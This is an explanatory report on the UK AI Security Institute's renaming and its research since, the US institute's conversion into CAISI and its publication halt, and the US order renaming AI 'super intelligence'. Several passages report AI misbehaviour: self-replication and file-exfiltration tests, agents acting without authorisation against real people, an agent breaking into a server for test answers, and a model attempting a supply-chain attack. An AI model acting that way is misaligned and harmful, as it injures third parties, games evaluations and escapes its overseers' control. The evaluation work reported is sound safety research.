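None of this bound the institute tightly. Ministers wrote that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas, and that the institute would adjust its activities within its mission. That mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", could justify almost any study of a new model. The institute was not a regulator, wouldn't certify any system as safe and had no say over releases. Fairness advocates who welcomed the launch could cite a fairly detailed list of intentions, but the institute had no duty to follow that list if a later minister changed it.

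### What Kyle removed

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. The institute would focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

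He then said the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Biased outputs and discrimination had been among the evaluation priorities of 2023, so excluding bias narrowed the institute's work, at least on paper. Freedom of speech had not been on that list, so ruling it out probably changed very little, though it may have reassured people who suspect that AI safety is a cover for censorship.

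Kyle wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but he cited no evidence. He ended his letter by warning that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, a subject many readers wouldn't expect under "security". He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

That passage shows that loss of control stayed in the institute's remit, contrary to an early reading of the announcement. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the possibility of AI "running amok". He linked the new name to Britain's wish to stay close to the Trump administration. Britain and the US had both refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit a few days earlier. The political motive is plausible, though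 Kyle didn't admit to one.

### Did the work change?

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His department announced at the same time that the institute would stop focusing on bias, so he can't have meant all of its work. Hogarth went further, telling reporters that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security".

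Hogarth's claim describes the institute's early testing better than its mandate. The first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the abilities of AI agents, and safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from before the renaming, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias. This is only weak evidence that the institute ignored bias. For example, a February 2024 post on its approach to evaluations includes "recent demonstrations", and one of them could have been a test for bias.

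There is also evidence against Hogarth's account. In October 2024 the institute offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic AI safety", the effects of AI on the institutions and services that use it. Meyer notes that it invited proposals on whether AI might reinforce social biases in transport or the emergency services. Someone at the institute therefore took the societal part of the mandate seriously enough to offer funding for research on it, four months before Kyle removed bias from the mandate.

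The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" by the exclusion. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, worried that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train models, the largest internet platforms would settle the question by themselves.

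Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the American research institute AI Now, objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and didn't mention bias. She was worried because AI companies were beginning to sell their models for military use. She argued that these models have security flaws of their own and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate, but feared that superficial tests would give military systems a "clean chit before they are ready".

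Birtwistle thought the government was narrowing the institute's job, while Khlaaf thought the institute might do the security job badly. Restoring the bias work would have satisfied Birtwistle but not Khlaaf, who wanted evaluations kept separate from industry partnerships. The institute hasn't met that condition. It calls itself an "independent technical partner to labs", relies on companies for access to unreleased models, and has signed research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

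Kyle, however, described the defence laboratory's role as helping to assess what advanced AI can do in dual-use science, which is different from approving a model for the armed forces. The AI Security Institute also publishes results that its partners are unlikely to welcome. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, it said it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

### Where the bias work was supposed to go

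Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, but it hadn't replied by the time he published. Kyle answered in his letter that his department was already handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of tackling bias and discrimination, and through its work on "AI assurance", which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

This was only a partial answer, even in February 2025. Helping an inventor fix a biased hiring tool is worthwhile, but it is different from having government scientists test frontier models for bias before release. The institute had access to those models, and Kyle didn't claim that either fairness programme did. If a company released a model that gave women worse career advice, the programmes might learn of it only when everyone else did.

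The answer weakened further in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up Kyle's old department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* moves online safety and disinformation to the culture department, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity to the housing department. AI strategy and the government's own use of AI go to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across Whitehall. The fact sheet doesn't mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge, AI assurance or bias in AI.

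The programmes may well have survived under one of these departments. A short fact sheet would leave out many small programmes, so its omission of these doesn't show that ministers closed them. But Kyle had told Parliament that one department would look after both security and bias, and that department no longer exists. An MP following up on his assurance would first have to find out which minister is now responsible.

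### What the institute has done since

In May 2025, three months after the renaming, the institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. A reader of Kyle's letter would have expected the first three. The fourth follows from his closing warning, and the last two come largely from the "societal impacts" of 2023.

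The criminal misuse team began by measuring whether models would help with crimes. It wrote requests, some openly harmful and some ambiguous, and reworded them many times to make a large set. One was for advice on embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors. A language model then graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these tests covered only single text questions and measured only compliance. A model that gave useless advice on embezzlement could therefore seem more dangerous than it was. To address this, the team planned uplift studies, which would compare people using a model with people using internet search.

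Researchers on autonomous systems study whether a model could escape human control. They borrow methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault trees, which start from a disaster and work backwards through the failures that could cause it. They also built 50 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. One tests whether a model can smuggle out a model's files while doing a legitimate job. The AI Security Institute reports that the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests cover component skills, often on simulated websites and networks, so the increase doesn't mean that models were copying themselves outside of tests.

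The institute also continued to study how AI influences people. In September 2025 it published a large study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and in December the journal *Science* published the institute's experiments on how AI models persuade people. In April 2026 the institute reported that the way users phrase a message affects how readily a model tells them what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. In June it released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether an AI system says it is an AI when asked.

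These studies contradict another claim in Meyer's report, that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks". The institute still researches misinformation, the social harm that Sunak's ministers named alongside bias. It seems to have kept the societal questions that concern users in general, such as whether a chatbot manipulates them, and dropped those about whether chatbots treat some groups worse than others. The two kinds of question can overlap. If RealityTest found that models lied about their identity more often in one language than another, a fairness researcher would consider that a kind of bias.

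The 2024 systemic safety grants also survived. The institute announced 20 awards in April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, worth at most £4 million in total if each stayed within the advertised limit. Its largest known grant programme, however, is for alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably behave as people intend. That programme, the Alignment Project, announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, when new partners brought its total funding to £27 million. Since partners contribute to that total, the comparison doesn't show how the institute divides its own money, but it does suggest where it has been most successful in raising funds.

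| Topic | Before February 2025 | Since February 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias and discrimination | An evaluation priority; part of a call for grants | Kyle excluded it; no post mentions it in a title or summary | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not among the evaluation priorities | Kyle excluded it | Little or none |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | An evaluation priority and the subject of early tests | Two of six research areas | Kept, with much more published on cyber |
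| Fraud and other crime | Cybercrime appeared among the priorities | A separate team, working with the Home Office | Expanded |
| Child sexual abuse | Not among the evaluation priorities | Named by Kyle; joint work with experts from late 2025 | Added |
| Loss of control | An evaluation priority | Tests of self-replication, sabotage and deception; the Alignment Project | Expanded |
| Manipulation and misinformation | An evaluation priority | Studies of persuasion, voters and sycophancy | Kept |
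| Privacy | An evaluation priority | Not a research area, though a joint test in 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information | Mostly unclear |
| AI at work | Not among the evaluation priorities | A pilot study of productivity, February 2026 | Added |

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham's reorganisation also moved the institute. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute described itself on the government's website as part of the Cabinet Office, which matches the fact sheet. At the end of that month the footer of the institute's own website still listed it under the abolished technology department, but the footer is probably out of date.

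The move doesn't seem to have changed the institute's stated purpose, which is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its May 2025 research agenda used the same words. The institute now shares a department with the officials who promote AI across the civil service. They might not welcome a report that the tools they are buying are unsafe, although Kyle's department had also combined promotion with testing.

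Hogarth warned at the time that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The institute's leadership has changed. Adam Beaumont, a former intelligence official, was interim director in June 2026, but by the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer in September and became vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes her decision to personal circumstances. Nothing public connects any of these changes to the reorganisation.

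Ministers have given the institute more money. In June 2026 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but did not say how many years the money would cover. The Treasury listed this funding under "AI Security", next to a new £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

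A month later, the institute's most prominent warning was about loss of control. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, described how AI systems might improve themselves without human involvement. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as writing that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". Burnham asked them to publish the letter. He then returned to the term the institute had dropped from its name, promising to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

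### Does the new name fit?

"Security" describes the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime well. It fits the work on loss of control only if an AI system can itself be a security threat, and some security officials now think it can. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, included AI systems that might evade human control among potential future threats, according to the House of Lords Library. He said he wasn't forecasting Hollywood films, but he expected MI5 and the institute to be thinking about the problem already.

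An incident at the institute itself in 2026 shows why its name can't determine whether such cases are about safety or security. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). Like the agent's break-in to a server for test answers, this was both a safety failure and a security incident. The institute titled its analysis "Investigating alignment failures" and also tightened the security of its test environment.

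Human influence fits the word "security" less well. Persuasion has some connection with national security, since a foreign government could use a persuasive chatbot to interfere in an election. The connection is much harder to see for a chatbot that overpraises a student's essay, or for a study of how much faster office workers finish their tasks. "Safety" would easily cover the overpraising chatbot, but neither word really covers the study of office workers.

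The institute hardly relies on the distinction between "safety" and "security". Neither its old mission statement nor its current one contains either word. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's home page still referred to making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". In May 2026 the institute agreed to share research and exchange staff with Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Despite their different names, the two bodies planned to work on the same evaluations.

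Kyle was mostly right that the work wouldn't change, but Birtwistle was right about the important exception, bias. Hogarth was right about what the institute had mainly tested, though not about everything ministers had asked it to do. The name "AI Security Institute" is useful because it leads outsiders to expect no bias audits, but it also leads them to expect less research on alignment and persuasion than the institute does.

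The AI Security Institute lists roughly 70 blog posts between its renaming and late October 2026. At least 15 concern models that might deceive, cheat or escape control, about ten concern the use of models for hacking or fraud, and four are labelled "Human Influence". These counts make the institute look more like a safety body than a security one, but they are a poor measure because a post may represent two years of work or two weeks. In its public agenda, the institute also lists dual-use science without giving details, and says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and aims. Its weapons work is therefore probably larger than the blog suggests, which would make the new name more accurate than it looks from outside.

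Publications also lag behind decisions. The persuasion experiments published in *Science* in December 2025 may have begun before anyone thought of renaming the institute. Suppose the institute had ten people studying human influence in January 2025 and has three today. It could still have published much the same list of posts by finishing old projects.

The institute publishes only total staff and spending. A breakdown by topic, for the months before the renaming and each year since, would settle most of the question of what changed. The figures for bias would be the most useful, because they would show whether Kyle closed a working programme or cancelled a plan that nobody had yet carried out.

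## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation?

The Commerce Department renamed the US institute in June 2025, but its staff kept testing American models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Their new list of duties also covered rival countries' AI and resistance to foreign regulation, and didn't mention bias. A year later, White House officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing reports on individual models, which was a bigger loss for the public than the earlier changes.

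### "Safe and trustworthy" AI

The Biden administration created the institute inside NIST in late 2023, following an executive order on AI. NIST also set up a research consortium of outside organisations. Its founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), gave the purpose as "safe and trustworthy" AI, a goal nearly every camp could accept. NIST invited any organisation "interested in AI safety" that could contribute expertise, products, data or models.

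This arrangement included the fairness camp's concerns. The original agreement with consortium members encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs, according to Genevieve Smith's *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* (2025).

The institute's own staff concentrated on dangerous capabilities. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let them test new models before and after release. The institute then tested one model from each company jointly with its British counterpart, drafted guidance for developers on managing the risks of their models, and hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies. NIST's list of the institute's output has about ten items from before the renaming, and none of their short descriptions mentions bias. As in Britain, the founding documents covered fairness advocates' concerns more than the early tests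 did.

### A new agreement for the partners

The vocabulary began to change soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February, a former senior Commerce official told Axios (*How AI safety is dying in government*, 2025) that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might have no short-term effect. The official was more worried that the government would know less about what the most powerful models could do.

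NIST then changed its agreement with the consortium's members. Genevieve Smith, citing a report in *Wired*, says NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to have. It also told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

Deleting "AI fairness" from the list of skills did not forbid anyone to study fairness, because the list did not set members' tasks. The new priority probably mattered more. Both versions of the agreement included work on bias, but "bias" meant discrimination in the first and political slant in the second. A researcher who found that a model marked down women's CVs would have been doing work the first version encouraged, but to fit the second she would have had to argue that the model's behaviour was ideological.

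NIST revised the arrangement again in May 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. Existing members didn't have to reapply, but they did have to sign an amendment. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July, lists the areas of work as measurement, standards, innovation, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption".

The amendment also restricts what members can say about the consortium in public. They may use one approved description, which gives the goal as "innovative and secure development and use of AI", and must send NIST any op-ed for clearance before publishing it. A civil rights group that joined therefore couldn't announce that it had done so to work on discrimination.

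"Bias" does appear in the consortium's new plans, in the name of a group called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. NIST will run the group with IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The group's goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Its description lists misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but doesn't mention discrimination. Another group, on assessing the risks and impacts of AI, may be better suited to the fairness camp's concerns.

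### The six functions

The institute nearly kept "Safety" in its name. Shortly before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the administration planned to adopt that name within days. One of its two sources had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the agency kept largely the same responsibilities. So at least one person drafting the policy apparently thought the word "safety" was compatible with it.

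On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which removed "safety" from the name. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses "safety" only in the institute's old name and "security" nine times, counting "cybersecurity", "biosecurity" and the Department of Homeland Security. It lists six functions for the renamed institute.

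| Function | Status | What the institute did before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Kept, with more stress on security | Drafted guidance for developers |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests for risks to national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Kept | Had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and tested a model from each |
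| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition | New, apart from the tests of American models | Tested American models for risks, without comparing countries |
| Look for vulnerabilities, back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | New | Published nothing of this kind |
| Work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Kept and widened | Set up a taskforce on national security testing with other agencies in November 2024 |
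| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and help secure American dominance of international standards | New purpose | Worked with foreign institutes on shared methods |

The June statement doesn't announce the end of any function. Its clearest omission is bias, since nothing in it matches the consortium's earlier work on discrimination. NIST had already rewritten the partners' agreement, so the statement confirmed that change more than it caused it.

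Political scientists call this kind of change *conversion*, which means giving an existing institution new purposes. Conversion was easy because the 2023 mandate was broad and no statute set out the institute's duties. Lutnick could keep the staff, the agreements with developers and the institute's place in NIST while changing much of their purpose.

Under the second function, the institute is to focus on "demonstrable risks", and how officials interpret "demonstrable" could matter a great deal. A tester can demonstrate today that a model finds flaws in software, but may struggle to demonstrate that a future model would escape its developer's control. A strict official could use the word to exclude much of what the catastrophic risk camp cares about. A more generous one could point out that the three risks in the statement are only examples, and argue that a test in which an agent disobeys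 its operator also demonstrates a risk.

The new functions also need different staff, since a virologist is unlikely to be an expert on foreign companies' use of DeepSeek or on a draft standard that American firms dislike.

### Lutnick's reason

Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards".

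The complaint does not describe the institute well. The institute could not regulate anyone, since its guidance and its agreements with developers were voluntary. Its public tests covered hazardous capabilities rather than opinions, and Lutnick gave no example of censorship.

He may have been thinking of less direct pressure. Voluntary guidance can become hard to ignore if large customers or courts start to rely on it, and critics who regard safety training as censorship could object to any government body that gives developers credit for their models' refusals. But by that reasoning, he should also have worried about the voluntary standards he was asking the same body to help write.

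In his next sentence, Lutnick promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". He had complained that other people used national security as a disguise, but he then used the phrase to describe his own limits on innovation, so an official can evidently share Wolfers's worry about the phrase and still find it useful.

Opponents of censorship got the statement's explanation for the change, the innovation camp got a "point of contact" in government and a defender against foreign rules, and national security officials got the assessments of adversaries. The fairness camp got nothing, while catastrophic risk researchers kept the tests they cared about most, though under another camp's term.

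### Continuity or new priorities?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the institute, welcomed the announcement. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, calling it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He took the focus on vulnerabilities and evaluation as a sign that the administration understood innovation and security belong together.

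A month later, Carvao (2025) wrote that the one-letter change from AISI to CAISI was "no accident". He saw it as a turn away from long-term risk reduction and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

Carson had a practical reason to stress continuity. Axios reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts earlier in the year, and its supporters wanted Congress and the administration to keep funding it. Calling the new centre a betrayal of the institute's mission would have made that funding harder to secure. This doesn't make him wrong, but his statement is better evidence of his strategy than of what the staff would do.

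The institute's later work partly supports both men. Carson was right that testing would continue, and by May 2026 the institute had agreements with more developers than before. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that testing continued even though observers had expected a shift from safety to acceleration.

But the institute's public reports changed as Carvao would have predicted. In 2024 it reported on two models, both American. After the renaming, it publicly assessed Chinese models and included American ones mainly for comparison. Readers of the later reports would have learned much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about what the institute found when it tested unreleased American ones.

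Other work served the innovation camp. NIST lists an initiative on AI agents meant to ensure that people adopt the technology "with confidence" and that different firms' agents can work together. It also lists a paper on the statistics of evaluation and another on monitoring AI systems after release. Any of the camps could use these papers, so Carvao's contrast between risk reduction and innovation is too sharp to describe them.

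### More agreements and fewer directors

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, and forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time.

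The institute's main job is to understand frontier models, and few people outside the companies that build them have the experience to do so. An official can reasonably ask whether a director is too close to a former employer. But if the objection applies to only one company, it looks more like part of the dispute than a rule about conflicts of interest.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took over later that month. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, these let the center test models before and after release. According to Axios, the department said it had renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI action plan. Fall said "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential for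 understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security.

Anthropic and OpenAI had signed their agreements with a "Safety Institute" whose mandate later changed. All five companies could still leave, because their agreements were voluntary.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months, and the department gave no reason. Reuters' headline, *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, still used "AI safety" 13 months after Lutnick had removed "safety" from the institute's name. A department official indicated that everyone had understood Fall's appointment as temporary from the start (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, his exit is weaker evidence of turmoil than Burns's. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and by November the institute still had no permanent director.

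### What stopped in June 2026

The main public account of the halt is the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out an executive order Trump had signed on 2 June. The order asks companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for government testing, up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other partners.

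The White House gave no official reason. A spokeswoman said that many agencies were working together on Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The link to the executive order therefore rests on anonymous sources, though the timing makes it plausible.

Those sources also described a struggle over who should run the tests. Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and that the order assigned a new group work that the institute was already doing. A national security memo published the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the institute. White House officials had also told the institute to take down the May announcement of its new agreements.

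Some of the institute's strongest defenders were companies whose models it tests. OpenAI called for the institute to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer praised the staff's expertise. Companies may prefer a civilian agency that knows their models to security officials who might delay a release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment whoever ran it. Both OpenAI and Sacks were speaking for innovation, but OpenAI wanted to strengthen the institute, while Sacks wanted testing to be less demanding.

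The halt on model assessments was incomplete. CAISI finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST (2026) published the assessment on 17 July, more than a month after Trump signed the order. Officials may have made an exception for a rival's model or temporarily relaxed the rule.

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the institute had "stopped publishing its research" by 8 November. That is too broad if "research" includes guidance and methods.

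| Work | After the reported halt |
| --- | --- |
| Reports on particular models | One, on GLM-5.2, in July |
| Tests of American models before release | Continued inside government |
| Guidance for developers | Ten practices for handling AI incidents, October |
| Benchmarks developed with partners | Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, October |
| Advice on methods | A draft on measuring uplift, November |

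A hospital choosing among three chatbots could learn from the draft on uplift how a good tester works, but not which chatbot an attacker can most easily hijack. A testing company might get more from the draft than from another report on DeepSeek.

The October guidance also shows that the institute can address the catastrophic risk camp's concerns under another name. The institute wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to ExecutiveGov, it covers incidents during training and evaluation in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine the controls on them. Its recommendations include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down and confirming containment before the agents resume work. Many researchers would call this a first step in dealing with loss of control. NIST based the guidance on established cybersecurity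 guidance and presented it as incident response, which fits within the 2025 mandate.

### Questions from Congress

According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Five Senate Democrats wrote to the administration on 3 August, but they mainly wanted to know how the government decides to restrict access to a model, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

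The government had recently forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The senators argued that such an unpredictable process could drive customers to Chinese open-weight models. They used the innovation camp's argument to ask for transparency, and that argument may have been more persuasive to this administration than an appeal to the public's right to know.

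The White House had by then met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework, but it hadn't said publicly what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents anyway.

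The safety reasons for keeping some test results secret don't obviously apply to a framework's deadlines or a list of participating agencies.

### Who listens to the institute?

The access cases also show that testing a model may have little effect on the decision to restrict it. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the company took it offline. Officials had also reportedly briefed Fall on its technical capabilities. Yet the decision to restrict the models came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the institute's evaluations apparently had little influence on it.

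No one in the federal government or at the companies was legally required to follow the institute's findings. The UK institute also lacks regulatory power, but Transformer described it as having more influence across its government. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that British testers had found, but none that American testers had found. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the American staff may have privately reported flaws that the companies didn't publish.

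In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute formally remained part of the Commerce Department. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the institute.

Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit technology companies. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. An adviser with direct access to the president has more influence than one whose published reports go unread, but the public cannot check advice given in private.

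The camps mean different things by independence. A security official may consider the institute independent enough if AI companies can't influence its results. A fairness advocate or a critic of censorship would probably also want it protected from the White House, since each can imagine a president calling an unwelcome finding biased.

### Ten million dollars for six functions

The institute had its regular $10 million for 2026 and was also spending half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, so Transformer put its funding for that year at about $15 million. The Associated Press says the UK institute has about eight times as much money, while Transformer says almost six. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, so they probably differ mainly because only Transformer counts the loan.

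If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the regular budget would pay for 40 people, or fewer than seven for each function, with nothing left for computing or laboratory work. The figures are illustrative, but they show why the institute can't do everything in Lutnick's statement thoroughly.

Some of the work is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers now have to examine every step. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for simple tasks like this.

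Lutnick's statement doesn't rank the six functions, so under the mandate the staff could do the biological tests first and leave the study of foreign adoption until they had more money, or do the reverse. A permanent director would normally set that order. Without one, the decision falls to Raman, who also runs the rest of NIST, or to the White House office that the staff now reportedly answer to.

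## What happened when the US government renamed AI "super intelligence"?

In autumn 2026 the US institute got its third name, because President Trump had changed the federal government's word for AI. Agencies now call AI "super intelligence", but federal law covers the same systems as before and the institute has the same six functions. The change matters more to people who already used "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than any that exist, because the government now uses nearly the same word for all AI, including spam filters.

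### What agencies have to write

Trump proposed the term to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, complaining that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He then held a poll on Truth Social, his social network. "Super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September.

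The full text of the order appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that isn't a statute. They don't have to change earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents, so Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" keeps its title. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", a phrase the order doesn't explain.

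Private companies can keep saying "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order places no duties on them and sets no penalties. The firm still advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings to federal agencies, and to keep the old term when they cite a law or contract that contains it.

A president can't amend an act of Congress by executive order, so this order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. An alert by the law firm Wiley, carried by Mondaq, summarizes that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The definition has no minimum level of ability, so "Super Intelligence" officially includes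 both a program that scores prospective tenants and the strongest frontier model.

### Why change the name?

The order's stated reason is that today's systems "far exceed" what scientists imagined when they named the field, and do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The White House also wanted to recognise the technology's "immense opportunity", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*.

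Hindustan Times suggests that Trump renamed AI to improve its reputation. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of people preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. This motive does not appear in the order, but Trump told the UN that the new name "sounds much better".

His complaint about "artificial" has some merit, since the word can mean "imitation", as in artificial flowers, as well as "made by people", as in artificial light. But "super" is misleading too. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said that the new term "exaggerates the current capacities of AI", according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called it "just marketing" and noted that developers have a strong interest in using such names. Someone who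 hears a hospital's scheduling software called super intelligence might trust it more than they should.

### The meaning it already had

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that only wins at chess doesn't qualify. Bostrom didn't say exactly how much better the intellect must be or in how many fields, but a tenant-screening program clearly doesn't meet the definition.

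Reporters noticed at once that the new name had another meaning. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) said Trump was trying to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art", and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) explained that the term already referred to hypothetical machines.

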